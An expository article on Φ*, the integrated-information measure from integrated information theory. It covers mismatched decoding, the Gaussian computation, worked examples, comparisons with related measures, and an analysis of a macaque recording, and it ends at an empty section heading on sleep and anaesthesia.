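# Φ*: measuring integrated information through mismatched decoding

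## Why integrated information is hard to measure from data

Φ* (pronounced "phi star") is a measure of how much information a system carries as a whole beyond what its parts carry separately. Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* as a form of integrated information that could be computed from recordings of brain activity. The concept comes from integrated information theory (IIT), the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory that consciousness corresponds to integrated information. If Tononi is right, the amount of integrated information, written Φ, should be high in a wakeful brain and low in deep anaesthesia or dreamless sleep. Testing that directly requires a way to measure Φ from data.

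IIT has gone through several versions, each with its own definition of Φ. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008) set out IIT 2.0 for small networks of idealised on-off elements. Oizumi and his co-authors chose this version over the later IIT 3.0 because Φ is simpler and easier to calculate in IIT 2.0.

### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Entropy measures uncertainty. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. Eight equally likely outcomes have 3 bits, since three yes-or-no questions are enough to find out which one occurred. For a variable X whose outcomes x have probabilities p(x), the formula is

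$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

For a system with a finite number of states, the maximum entropy distribution is the one in which every state is equally likely.

Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average after one learns Y. The difference between the two is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$$

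Mutual information is never negative, and it is symmetric in its two variables. Neuroscientists often compute it between a stimulus and the brain's response. In IIT, the two variables are the past and present states of the same system, separated by a time lag τ, because Tononi holds that consciousness does not depend on anything an outside observer might compare the brain with.

One of Balduzzi and Tononi's examples has three logic gates, each of which fires only if the other two were both firing a moment earlier. There are eight possible past states, so the initial uncertainty is 3 bits. If the gates are now off-off-on, only one past state could have produced that pattern, so observing it removes all 3 bits. If all three are off, four past states could have produced that pattern, so observing it removes only 1 bit. The other four past states each lead to a different pattern, so the average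 reduction in uncertainty across all eight, which is the mutual information, is 2 bits.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence between two probability distributions is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. If someone believes a coin is fair but it always lands heads, the divergence of their belief from the truth is 1 bit. Balduzzi and Tononi use the divergence to compare what can be inferred about a system's past from the present state of the whole with what can be inferred when each part is considered separately, using only its own present state.

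### The whole beyond the parts

A system can hold a lot of information without integrating it. Balduzzi and Tononi imagine a digital camera with a sensor made of a million on-off photodiodes. The sensor has 2^1,000,000 possible states, so entering any one of them yields a million bits. Yet the camera would work exactly as before if its chip were cut into separate photodiodes, because no photodiode affects any other. Balduzzi and Tononi argue that only the information lost in such a cut matters for consciousness.

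To put a number on it, divide a system X into m parts, M₁ to M_m. Averaged over all present states, the Φ of IIT 2.0 is the mutual information between past and present in the whole system, minus the sum of the same quantity for each part:

$$\Phi = I_{\max}(X_{\text{past}};X_{\text{now}}) - \sum_{k=1}^{m} I_{\max}(M_{k,\text{past}};M_{k,\text{now}})$$

The labels "past" and "now" mark states a time τ apart, and "max" marks the assumption that every past state was equally likely.

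If two on-off elements each copy the other's last state, the system has 2 bits of mutual information between its past and present, because the present pair of states determines the past pair. Each element taken separately has zero bits, since its present state depends on its partner's past and not its own. Φ is therefore 2 bits. If two such pairs are placed side by side with no link between them, the whole system has 4 bits, but each pair accounts for 2 of them, so Φ is zero when the system is divided between the pairs.

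Φ is calculated as if every past state were equally likely. This makes it a property of the system's mechanism, because the calculation covers everything the system could do, including things it may never do in practice.

### Two obstacles

The same assumption is an obstacle to computing Φ from a recording. Electrodes record voltages, which vary continuously, and no probability distribution can be uniform over the whole number line. A maximum entropy distribution does exist if one adds constraints, such as a fixed mean and variance, which give a Gaussian. But *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective* (Oizumi, Amari and colleagues, 2015), the preprint of the Φ* paper, points out that no principle determines which constraints to choose. Φ for a continuous system would then depend on an arbitrary choice.

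The other obstacle is that the formula requires the transition probability matrix, which gives the probability of each next state from every possible state. Even if every channel were a clean on-off switch, 64 channels would have about 1.8 × 10^19 states. A year of recording at a thousand samples per second would yield only about 3 × 10^10 samples, so nearly all the states would never appear. An experimenter might try to force the brain into each state by stimulating some neurons and silencing others, which the preprint calls "technically extremely demanding".

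Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, had already described both problems and added another. The 2008 definition assumes that a system's next state depends only on its current one. For a system with a longer memory, one must also decide what to assume about the earlier states. Barrett and Seth saw no good reason to prefer making them all random over setting all but the latest to zero, or the reverse.

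### The empirical distribution and the two measures it produced

To solve this, they replaced the equally likely pasts with the empirical distribution, the probabilities of the states as they occur in the data. This works for continuous signals and for systems with memory, as long as the statistics do not drift during the recording. If the signals are roughly Gaussian, the calculation needs only their variances and covariances, which are easy to estimate.

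The change also affects what the result means. Barrett and Seth describe their version as a measure of a process, or what a system has been doing, while Balduzzi and Tononi's is closer to a measure of capacity. In *Measuring Integrated Information*, Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) warn against treating any of the empirical measures as approximations of the Φ in IIT.

There was a further complication. One can write the Φ of IIT 2.0 either with mutual information, as above, or with conditional entropy, as the extra uncertainty about the past that results from splitting the system. Putting the empirical distribution into each form gives two measures:

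$$\Phi_I = I(X_{\text{past}};X_{\text{now}}) - \sum_{k=1}^{m} I(M_{k,\text{past}};M_{k,\text{now}})$$

$$\Phi_H = \sum_{k=1}^{m} H(M_{k,\text{past}}\,|\,M_{k,\text{now}}) - H(X_{\text{past}}\,|\,X_{\text{now}})$$

Under maximum entropy the two forms are equal. To see why they now come apart, replace each mutual information in Φ_I by an entropy minus a conditional entropy, and subtract the result from Φ_H. The conditional entropies cancel, which leaves

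$$\Phi_H - \Phi_I = \sum_{k=1}^{m} H(M_{k,\text{past}}) - H(X_{\text{past}})$$

The difference between Φ_H and Φ_I is the summed entropy of the parts minus the entropy of the whole. It reflects how strongly the parts correlate at a single moment. If every past state is equally likely, the parts are independent and their entropies add up to that of the whole, so the difference is zero. This is seldom the case in recorded data. For example, if two units flip at random but always agree, each unit has 1 bit of entropy, and the pair together also has 1 bit. The parts' entropies sum to 2 bits, so Φ_H exceeds Φ_I by 1 bit.

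Barrett and Seth found that the two measures behaved similarly on their test networks and chose to focus on Φ_I. However, Oizumi and colleagues note that the random inputs to different units in those networks were uncorrelated, and that correlated inputs make the two measures differ.

### Two requirements

Oizumi and colleagues require any measure of integrated information to be non-negative and no greater than the mutual information between the whole system's past and present. Both conditions follow from reading Φ as the information a whole has beyond its parts. This surplus should be zero when the parts account for all the information or when there is none, and it cannot exceed the total.

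The original Φ meets both conditions. It cannot be negative because it is an average of Kullback-Leibler divergences, and it cannot exceed the information in the whole system because it equals that information minus terms that are never negative. Of the two replacements, Φ_I can be negative and Φ_H can exceed the information in the whole system.

The lower bound is the more debatable of the two. Φ_I turns negative when the parts carry the same information, because the subtraction removes that information once for each part that has it. Mediano and colleagues call a negative value "conceptually awkward" for a measure of integration but reasonable for a measure of net synergy, a balance between the information the parts provide only jointly and the information they duplicate. On that reading, a positive Φ_I still shows that the whole predicts better than the parts do, but a zero or negative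 value does not show that integration is absent. This is a legitimate use of Φ_I, but IIT needs a scale on which zero means no integration.

### Where to cut the system

Every formula so far requires a partition, a division of the system into non-overlapping parts, and the result can depend heavily on which partition is used. For the two unlinked couples, a cut between the couples gives zero, while a cut that separates each element from its partner gives 4 bits. In *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), Tononi proposed looking for the informational "weakest link", the division at which the least information is lost. In IIT this is the minimum information partition, and Φ is the information lost across it.

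Without a correction for size, that rule usually picks an uninteresting cut that splits a single element from the rest. One element can share only a little information with the others, so separating it loses almost none. Balduzzi and Tononi therefore divide the loss across each partition by the maximum entropy of its smallest part multiplied by the number of other parts. They choose the partition with the lowest corrected loss and then report the uncorrected loss across it.

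This two-step procedure can make the value of Φ unstable. In one eight-element network that Barrett and Seth simulated, two cuts had nearly identical corrected losses, 0.0213 and 0.0218, but different uncorrected ones, 0.1266 and 0.0966. Small sampling errors were enough to change which cut was chosen. With 3,000 data points, six of ten runs came close to the true value; with 10,000, only four did. In another network, gradually weakening a single connection made the measure jump. Most of their networks gave stable values, but Barrett and Seth concluded that the dependence on an arbitrary correction makes it hard to regard Φ as a physical quantity, which IIT requires it to be.

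The correction fails for continuous signals. The continuous counterpart of entropy can be negative. For example, a quantity spread evenly over an interval of length one half has an entropy of −1 bit. Dividing by a negative number would reverse the ranking of the partitions. This kind of entropy also depends on the units, so switching from volts to millivolts could change which partition is the weakest link. Later versions of the theory have not settled on a replacement. IIT 3.0 has no correction, while *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) divides by the number of possible connections that span the parts.

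Searching every possible division of a system also becomes impractical as the system grows. Each of n elements can go on either side of a two-part cut, which gives 2^n arrangements. Half of these are mirror images of the other half, and one of the remainder leaves the system whole, so there are 2^(n−1) − 1 distinct cuts. For 64 channels that is about 9 × 10^18. A computer checking a million per second would need nearly 300,000 years, and divisions into three or more parts would add many more. In *Different Approximation Methods for Calculation of Integrated Information Coefficient in the Brain*, an exhaustive search was practical for at most 15 neurons, but the recordings, made during learning, contained up to 56.

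Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2017), in *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, sped up the search by building a short list of candidate cuts. They estimated that for Φ_H, searching a system of 100 elements would take about 197 seconds, compared with 10^25 seconds for an exhaustive search. On systems small enough to check, the method always found the right cut for Φ_H, but they did not test it on Φ*. They also left out the size correction because it disrupts the mathematical structure the algorithm relies on, and leaving it out brings back the bias towards splitting off single elements. Toker and Sommer (2016), in *Moving Past the Minimum Information Partition*, cut the network along its most distinct modules instead of searching for the minimum information partition.

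When Oizumi and colleagues applied Φ* to 64 channels of monkey brain activity, they avoided searching for a partition by using the atomic one, which treats every channel as a separate part. This partition gives the highest Φ* because it ignores every interaction between channels. Their figure is therefore an upper bound on Φ* across the weakest link, which is the value IIT calls for.

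## How Φ* is defined and computed

Once a partition is in place, the remaining problem is to say how much information the parts carry by themselves. The sum that Φ_I uses can come to more than the whole system has. Oizumi and colleagues replaced that sum with a quantity they write as I*, the information about the past that one could still recover from the present state while treating the parts as independent. Φ* is the difference:

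$$\Phi^* = I - I^*$$

### A sender, a channel and a receiver

The idea behind I* comes from communication theory. A sender and a receiver agree on a codebook, a list of code words, each N symbols long. The sender transmits one code word over a noisy channel that alters some of the symbols, and the receiver must work out which one was sent. A receiver who knows how the channel behaves does best by maximum likelihood decoding, which means choosing the code word most likely to have produced the received sequence.

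A bigger codebook conveys more information per word, but its words are easier to confuse. By Claude Shannon's channel coding theorem, long enough code words can make errors as rare as one likes, provided the codebook has fewer than about 2^(NI) words, where N is the number of symbols in a word and I is the mutual information between an input symbol and the matching output symbol. A channel that flips 11% of its bits at random has an I of about 0.5 bits, so a codebook of 1,000-bit words can have roughly 2^500 of them.

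In mismatched decoding, the receiver applies the same method with a wrong model of the channel. Suppose a channel consists of two binary lines, one flipping 11% of its bits and the other 30%. A receiver who knows the two error rates can get 0.62 bits from each joint use of the lines. A receiver who believes the lines are equally noisy gives both equal weight. With a random codebook, that receiver's rate is 0.54 bits, according to a formula in *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Mismatched Decoding* (Scarlett, Guillén i Fàbregas and colleagues, 2020).

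Oizumi and his co-authors credit I* to a 1994 paper by the information theorist Neri Merhav and three colleagues. Peter Latham and Sheila Nirenberg brought it into neuroscience in 2005, and Oizumi, with four other colleagues, first applied it to neural data in 2010. In that earlier work, the channel's input was a stimulus and its output was the response of a group of neurons. I* measured how much a decoder could learn about the stimulus while ignoring the correlations between neurons. For Φ*, the input is the system's past state, the output is its present state, and the channel is the system's dynamics.

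### The split model and β

Write x for the past state of the whole system and y for its present state, with x_k and y_k for the states of part k. The true model of the channel is p(y|x). The wrong model, q, multiplies together each part's own transition probabilities:

$$q(y\,|\,x) = \prod_{k=1}^{m} p(y_k\,|\,x_k)$$

These probabilities come from the data, so they describe how each part behaves when observed on its own. This can differ from how the part would behave if its connections to the other parts were cut. Suppose unit 1 has no connection to itself and takes all its input from unit 2, but the two units are usually in the same state. Unit 1's past will then predict its present quite well, because it usually matches unit 2's past, which is the input to unit 1.

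The information available to a receiver who uses q is

$$I^* = \max_{\beta}\, I^*(\beta), \qquad I^*(\beta) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{q(y\,|\,x)^{\beta}}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,q(y\,|\,x')^{\beta}}$$

The distribution of past states, p(x'), is the true one, including any correlations between the parts. Only the transition probabilities are wrong. If q were the true model, the best β would be 1 and the formula would reduce to ordinary mutual information.

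Φ* is easy to compute for the two elements from the previous section that copy each other's last state. Each element's own past gives no information about its present, so q is the same for every past state and cancels out of the fraction. I* is therefore zero, and Φ* is the full 2 bits, the same as Φ.

The exponent β controls how heavily the receiver relies on the model. A value below 1 flattens the differences between likely and unlikely pasts, and a value above 1 exaggerates them. The receiver's decisions stay the same for any positive β, because raising every likelihood to the same positive power preserves their order. β can therefore be chosen to give the highest rate. Scarlett and colleagues note that fixing it at 1 can produce a negative rate.

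That freedom depends on the receiver always choosing the most likely code word under the model. Molina and Guillén i Fàbregas (2026), in *Mismatch Capacity under Stochastic Decoding*, studied a receiver that instead picks code words at random, in proportion to their likelihoods under the model. If the channel flips 10% of bits and the model's flip rate is 25%, this receiver can reach only 0.426 bits, while a maximum likelihood receiver with the same model reaches the full 0.531.

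Finding the best β is easy because I*(β) is concave, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. The only term that is not linear in β is the negative logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The logarithm of such a sum is convex, so its negative is concave. Mediano and colleagues give this proof for Gaussian systems. Oizumi and his co-authors call the function convex, but the method they recommend, gradient ascent, is the right one for a concave function.

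### Why Φ* stays within its bounds

Both requirements from the previous section, that Φ* is at least zero and at most I, follow from the formula in a few lines.

When β is zero, every q^β equals 1, so the fraction equals 1 and its logarithm is zero. Since I* is the maximum over all β, it is at least zero, and Φ* is therefore at most I.

For the other bound, use Bayes' rule to work out what the receiver would believe about the past after seeing y:

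$$q_\beta(x\,|\,y) = \frac{p(x)\,q(y\,|\,x)^{\beta}}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,q(y\,|\,x')^{\beta}}$$

This is the mismatched posterior. The fraction in I*(β) is just this posterior divided by p(x). Mutual information has the same form, with the true posterior p(x|y) on top. Subtracting one from the other cancels p(x) and leaves

$$I - I^*(\beta) = \sum_y p(y)\, D_{KL}\big(p(x\,|\,y)\,\|\,q_\beta(x\,|\,y)\big)$$

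A Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative, so I*(β) cannot exceed I for any β, and Φ* cannot fall below zero.

The last equation also lets us interpret Φ* without reference to code words, as the average divergence between the correct conclusion about the past and the conclusion reached by treating the parts separately, with β chosen to minimize this average. The Φ of IIT 2.0 is an average divergence of the same kind, but Φ* takes the distribution of past states from the data and has an adjustable exponent.

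The bounds would hold for any wrong model, because neither step used the fact that q splits the system into parts. The case for Φ* as a measure of *integration* therefore has to come from the choice of q.

### Independent parts and identical parts

Suppose the past states of the parts are independent of one another, so that p(x) is a product of separate terms. The sum over x' then breaks up too, and I*(β) becomes a sum with one term for each part. Each term describes a receiver who is decoding a single part with the correct model of that part. It peaks at β = 1, where it equals the part's own mutual information. All the terms peak at the same β, which gives

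$$I^* = \sum_{k=1}^{m} I(M_{k,\text{past}};M_{k,\text{now}})$$

Φ* equals Φ_I when the parts' past states are independent of each other. Under the maximum entropy distribution they always are, so Φ* equals the original Φ, as Oizumi and colleagues prove in the supplement to their preprint. The argument does not require every past state to be equally likely. Φ*, Φ_I and Φ_H also agree in recorded data if the parts are independent at any single moment, so any disagreement among the three comes from correlations between the parts.

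In the extreme case, two parts are always in the same state. The split model multiplies the same transition probability by itself, so q(y|x) is the square of the true value and the receiver counts the same evidence twice. Setting β to 1/2 undoes the squaring, so the mismatched posterior becomes the true one, I* equals I, and Φ* is zero. With n identical parts, the best β is 1/n. Φ_I has no such adjustment and equals −I for two identical parts.

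So Φ* is zero both when the parts are independent and when they are perfect copies of each other. This follows from the definition, because ignoring the links between the parts loses no information in either case. A Φ* of zero therefore cannot by itself distinguish a system with no coupling from one whose parts always match.

Mediano and colleagues show that, for Gaussian systems, rescaling a recording channel does not change Φ*. It is less clear whether reversing time changes it. Oizumi and colleagues suggest that it does not, because mutual information is symmetric. The mutual information I is symmetric, but I* relies on forward transition probabilities, and Mediano and colleagues list the time symmetry of Φ* as unknown.

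### Is I* the most a mismatched receiver could get?

The preprint describes I* as the rate at which a receiver with the wrong model can obtain information. This is correct for random codebooks, but a carefully designed codebook can achieve a higher rate.

The formula for I* is what information theorists call the generalised mutual information, the rate achievable when each symbol of each code word is drawn independently at random. It is a lower bound on the mismatch capacity, the highest rate achievable with any codebook. In the example of the two noisy lines, a more structured codebook recovers the full 0.62 bits, even though the receiver still decodes as if the lines were equally noisy.

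Another well-known rate, the LM rate, applies to codebooks in which any given symbol appears equally often in every codeword. It is never higher than the mismatch capacity and never lower than the generalised mutual information, which it sometimes exceeds. For one three-symbol channel that Scarlett and his co-authors describe, the best values are 0.599 bits for the LM rate and 0.585 bits for the generalised mutual information. Using the mismatch capacity itself would avoid the choice between these rates, but according to Molina and Guillén i Fàbregas, as of 2026 it still has no general formula in terms of a single use of the channel.

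The choice of Φ* is somewhat arbitrary, because one could subtract the LM rate from I instead. The result would never be larger than Φ*, and it would also satisfy both requirements, because the LM rate also lies between zero and I. The two requirements therefore rule out Φ_I and Φ_H but not this alternative. One argument for Φ* is that nobody designs a codebook for a brain, and there is no obvious reason to credit a system with information that only a specially built code could extract. The divergence form of Φ* also makes sense without a codebook, and is probably the safer way to read it.

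### The shortcut for Gaussian signals

For large systems, the sums in I* are as impractical to compute as those in Φ. But if the signals are Gaussian, I*, like Φ, can be computed from covariances alone, which for 64 channels are about 6,200 distinct numbers.

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the system at one moment, and assume that it does not change over time. For each part, find the linear rule that best predicts its present from its own past. Put the coefficients of these rules into a matrix B and the covariances of their prediction errors into a matrix W, with zeros wherever an entry would link two different parts. For N variables, the formula that Oizumi and his co-authors derived then simplifies to

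$$I^*(\beta) = \tfrac12 \log\left|\mathbf{1} + \beta W^{-1} B\Sigma B^{T}\right| + \tfrac12 \operatorname{Tr}\!\left[\Sigma\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}W + B\Sigma B^{T}\right)^{-1}\right] - \frac{\beta N}{2}$$

Here **1** is the identity matrix, the vertical bars denote a determinant, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The full mutual information is half the logarithm of the ratio of |Σ| to the determinant of the past's covariance given the present.

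Mediano and his co-authors state that the formula in the 2016 paper is incorrect. They derived a replacement and confirmed it by numerical integration, but they also found that the original simulations matched their own, probably because the two formulas are equal. The replacement changes the original's βN/2 to β/2 times the average squared prediction error of the split model, with each part's errors measured against their covariance in W. Since W contains the covariances of the same errors, each part contributes exactly its number of variables and the total is N, so either version can be used.

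The original paper states that the best β solves a quadratic equation, but for the two-unit model below, the equation is of the fourth degree. The difference hardly matters in practice, because a computer can find the peak of a concave curve almost instantly.

The Gaussian assumption is a more serious limitation. Covariances capture only linear relationships, and Mediano and his co-authors point out that the spiking of neural populations is often far from Gaussian. They know of no way to estimate I* for continuous signals with arbitrary distributions, whereas nearest-neighbour methods can estimate Φ_I and Φ_H.

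### Two coupled units

The main test case in the 2016 paper is small enough to work by hand. Two units each take the sum of both units' previous values, multiply it by a connection strength a, and add random noise:

$$X_t = a\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}X_{t-1} + E_t, \qquad \Sigma(E)=\begin{pmatrix}1&c\\c&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The noise has variance 1 in each unit and correlation c between the units. The system is stable when a is between −1/2 and 1/2.

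It helps to replace the two units by their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The sum depends on its own past with a coefficient of 2a. The difference has no memory at all, because both units receive the same input and it cancels. Their variances are

$$s_+ = \frac{1+c}{1-4a^2}, \qquad s_- = 1-c$$

All the information about the past is in the sum, so I = −½ ln(1 − 4a²), which does not depend on the noise correlation. The natural logarithm gives I in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

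Next, consider one unit alone. Its variance is v = (s₊ + s₋)/2. The best prediction of its present from its own past uses a coefficient b = a·s₊/v and leaves an error variance w = v(1 − b²). Its own mutual information is −½ ln(1 − b²). Subtracting two of these from I gives Φ_I, and adding ½ ln(v²/(s₊s₋)) to Φ_I gives Φ_H. The Gaussian formula becomes

$$I^*(\beta) = \sum_{s\,=\,s_+,\,s_-}\left[\tfrac12\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\beta b^2 s}{w}\right)+\frac{\beta s}{2(w+\beta b^2 s)}\right]-\beta$$

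The table gives the results for three settings, with information in nats.

| | a = 0.4, c = 0 | a = 0.4, c = 0.4 | a = 0, c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₊ | 2.778 | 3.889 | 1.900 |
| s₋ | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| v | 1.889 | 2.244 | 1.000 |
| b | 0.588 | 0.693 | 0 |
| w | 1.235 | 1.166 | 1.000 |
| I | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0 |
| Sum of the units' own information | 0.425 | 0.655 | 0 |
| Best β | 0.88 | 0.74 | any |
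| I* | 0.364 | 0.460 | 0 |
| Φ_I | 0.086 | −0.144 | 0 |
| Φ_H | 0.211 | 0.241 | 0.830 |
| **Φ*** | **0.147** | **0.051** | **0** |

With no connections and highly correlated noise, the past contains no information about the present. Φ* and Φ_I are both zero, as they should be, but Φ_H is 0.830, entirely because of the correlated noise.

The first two columns have the same connections and the same total information. As the noise becomes more correlated, each unit's past becomes a better substitute for the other's, so b rises from 0.588 to 0.693, although the actual connection from each unit to itself stays at 0.4. The sum of the units' own information then exceeds the total, and Φ_I becomes negative. By calculation, this happens at a c of about 0.15; Oizumi and his co-authors put it at roughly 0.2.

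Φ* also falls, from 0.147 to 0.051, but remains positive. Tuning β matters little in the first column, where leaving it at 1 would give a loss of 0.151 nats. It matters more in the second, where the loss would be 0.075 nats, about 50% more than the true Φ*. As c approaches 1, the units become copies of each other, the best β falls to 1/2, and Φ* goes to zero, even though the connections are as strong as before.

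## Φ* and other measures on simulated networks and brain recordings

Geometric integrated information (Φ_G), integrated synergy (ψ) and causal density also meet the two requirements. They differ from Φ* in what they remove from a system when they treat its parts as separate.

### What each measure removes

*Geometry of Information Integration* (Amari, Tsuchiya and Oizumi, 2017) treats every joint distribution of past and present states as a point in a space. The models that are split in a particular way form a surface in that space. Integrated information is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the real system to the nearest point on the surface.

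Φ_H comes from a strict split that removes every link from one part's past to another part's present, along with any dependence between the present states that the past does not explain. Models split this way cannot reproduce noise that affects two units at once, so Φ_H counts such noise as integration.

Φ_G, which the same three researchers introduced in 2016, removes only the links from past to present between different parts:

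$$\Phi_G = \min_q D_{KL}\big(p(x,y)\,\|\,q(x,y)\big), \qquad q(y_k\,|\,x) = q(y_k\,|\,x_k)\ \text{for every part } k$$

The present states may still depend on one another in any way that respects this condition.

For Φ*, the surface is a curve because only β can vary. For two on-off elements, the Φ_G surface has eight free parameters. Amari and colleagues proved that Φ_H is never smaller than Φ_G, but they found no such ordering between Φ* and Φ_G. They prefer Φ_G because it isolates the influence of one part on another. In a Gaussian system, the nearest model on the Φ_G surface has no connections between units, while the models behind Φ* may have them. "Influence" here is statistical, whereas IIT defines causes by intervening on the system. Φ_G is harder to compute, since even Gaussian signals require a numerical search over many parameters.

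Integrated synergy, which Virgil Griffith proposed in 2014, uses partial information decomposition. This framework sorts the information that several sources give about a target. Redundant information is available from more than one source, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from the sources in combination. If a light is on whenever exactly one of two switches is up, neither switch alone reveals anything about the light, but together they determine it. ψ keeps only the synergy:

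$$\psi = I(X_{\text{past}};X_{\text{now}}) - I_\cup(M_{1,\text{past}},\dots,M_{m,\text{past}};X_{\text{now}})$$

I_∪ is the information that the parts' pasts, taken separately, provide about the whole system's present. It therefore includes the information a part's past provides about other parts, which Φ* does not count toward that part's contribution. Information theorists have not agreed on how to measure redundancy, which is a problem for ψ.

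Causal density does not split the system at all. It averages the flow of information from each part to each other part, after allowing for everything the remaining pasts already predict:

$$CD = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} I\big(M_{i,\text{past}};M_{j,\text{now}}\,\big|\,\text{all other pasts}\big)$$

The table shows the four measures for the pair of elements that copy each other's last state and for the two coupled Gaussian units from the previous section, which have a connection strength of 0.4 and noise correlation c.

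| | Copying pair (bits) | c = 0 (nats) | c = 0.4 (nats) | c near 1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ* | 2 | 0.147 | 0.051 | 0 |
| Φ_G | 1 | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| ψ | 0 or 1 | 0.193 | 0.107 | 0 |
| Causal density | 1 | 0.106 | 0.077 | 0 |

Φ* is larger than Φ_G for the copying pair and smaller for the coupled units, so neither measure bounds the other. For the copying pair, a model with the links cut can still make the two present states match if and only if the two past states matched. This recovers 1 of the 2 bits, so Φ_G is 1 bit.

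The two values of ψ come from two definitions of redundancy. Under Mediano and colleagues' definition for discrete systems, ψ is zero because each element's past fully determines its partner's present, so the two elements together provide no further information. For Gaussian signals, they set I_∪ to the information from the single most informative part. That rule would give a ψ of 1 bit for the copying pair.

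### Eight-unit networks

Mediano and colleagues argue that a good measure should fall to zero as c approaches 1. Φ*, ψ and causal density do, but Φ_I, Φ_H and Φ_G do not. Φ_H grows without limit. Φ_G stays constant, which is not clearly a fault, since the connections it is meant to measure have not changed.

Mediano and his co-authors then compared all six measures on networks of eight Gaussian units and found that no two agreed in every test. To keep differences between the original papers' partitions from confusing the comparison, they always cut the network into two groups of four. They took each measure's lowest value across the 35 ways to do this.

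One test compared the measures on six networks with different wiring patterns and uncorrelated noise. Φ* was highest for a one-way ring, in which each unit receives input only from the unit before it, and lowest for a network in which every unit connects to every other. Φ_I gave the same order for all six networks. Φ_G and ψ were also highest for the one-way ring and lowest for the fully connected network, but two networks in between switched places. Φ_H and causal density were highest for a network that earlier researchers had optimised for high Φ.

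The ring scores high largely because of how the researchers equalised the networks. They scaled each connection matrix so that its largest eigenvalue had a magnitude of 0.9. All eight eigenvalues of the one-way ring have that magnitude, while the fully connected network has one at 0.9 and seven at about 0.13. By calculation, the ring's past therefore carries 6.64 nats of information about its present, while the fully connected network's past carries only 0.89 nats, which is also the upper limit on that network's Φ*. The ring's Φ* is 1.66 nats, because the best cut breaks two links carrying 0.83 nats each. Equalising the networks differently could change their ranking.

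None of the measures identified networks with intricate wiring. Mediano and colleagues ranked the same six networks by small-world index, which is high when a network has both tight local clusters and short paths between nodes. They report that this ranking has a correlation of about −0.4 with the rankings by Φ*, Φ_G and ψ, but the correlation calculated from their printed rankings is almost exactly zero for Φ*.

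The effect of shared noise on Φ* depended on the network. As the noise became more correlated, Φ* fell steeply in the two-unit model and more gently in one of the optimised eight-unit networks. Averaged over 50 random networks at each setting, Φ* rose, as did the total information between past and present, which raises the upper limit on Φ*. ψ and causal density fell on the same random networks. Without other knowledge of the system, one therefore cannot tell whether a change in Φ* comes from connections or from shared noise.

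Φ*, Φ_G, ψ and causal density all tended to peak in random networks with an intermediate average correlation between units. Many researchers expect this of a measure of complexity, since systems of independent units and systems of fully synchronized units are both simple. Mediano and his co-authors concluded that Φ*, ψ and causal density were worth developing further, but found Φ_I too erratic to use on data.

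### Are the two requirements right?

The case against Φ_I and Φ_H rests on the bounds that Oizumi and his co-authors set, and both bounds have critics.

*Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (Tegmark, 2016) classifies measures by four choices: how to approximate the system by separate parts, which probability distributions to compare, what to treat as known about the current state, and how to measure the difference between the distributions. These choices give 420 possible combinations, but most are zero, undefined or identical to others. Φ* and Φ_H differ only in how they measure the difference between the distributions.

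Because of this difference, Φ* cannot exceed the information that a system's past carries about its present, while Φ_H cannot exceed the information that one part's history carries about the other's. Φ_H can therefore be positive when only shared noise links the parts, as with the two units that flip at random but always match.

Tegmark calls it "debatable" whether this should count as integration, since no information passes between the two units, but information from a common source enters both and links them. The answer depends on what the measure is meant to capture. The upper bound follows if integrated information is the part of a system's information about its own past that is lost when the system is split, but there is no particular reason to require the bound if integrated information is any dependence that develops between the parts. For brain recordings there is also a practical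 argument for the bound, because neighbouring electrodes pick up some of the same electrical field, so their signals share fluctuations even where the tissue beneath them does not interact.

The objection to the lower bound is that a negative Φ_I is informative. Mediano and colleagues read it as redundancy between the parts, and partial information decomposition makes this more precise. With two sources and one target, the information the sources give together minus the sum of what each gives alone equals the synergy minus the redundancy. Φ_I is a similar difference, except that each part predicts its own future, so a negative value means that redundancy outweighs synergy. In the coupled units with c = 0.4, Φ* is positive because ignoring the links loses some information, while Φ_I is negative because redundancy is the larger effect.

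Φ* meets both bounds but lacks some other properties that IIT requires. Tegmark notes that in IIT, a part that only sends information to the rest of a system, or only receives it, lies outside the conscious system. His example is the retina, which affects the brain but receives nothing back. A measure that followed IIT on this point would be zero across a cut between the retina and the brain. Φ* is generally positive there, because ignoring the one-way link still loses information. Φ* also averages over all the states a system visits, while IIT assigns a value to each state.

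### An awake monkey

To see whether the bounds matter in real data, Oizumi and colleagues computed the measures from brain recordings of an awake macaque. The recordings came from 128 electrodes on the surface of its left hemisphere. The researchers subtracted the signals of neighbouring electrodes to reduce shared electrical noise, which left 64 channels. They used the atomic partition, assumed Gaussian signals, and averaged the covariances over ten minutes of recording.

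As the lag between past and present increased from 1 to 500 milliseconds, the total information fell steadily. Φ* rose to a peak at about 20 milliseconds and then declined, staying between zero and the total throughout. Φ_I was negative at short lags. Φ_H stayed large at long lags, where the past carried almost no information about the present.

Φ* was guaranteed to stay within its bounds, but the recording shows that Φ_I and Φ_H violate theirs in a real brain as well as in contrived examples. The peak probably arises because a channel's voltage barely changes in a millisecond, so its own past is enough to predict it, while after half a second nothing predicts it well. The analysis covered only waking data, so it provides no evidence about consciousness.

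### Sleep and anaesthesia

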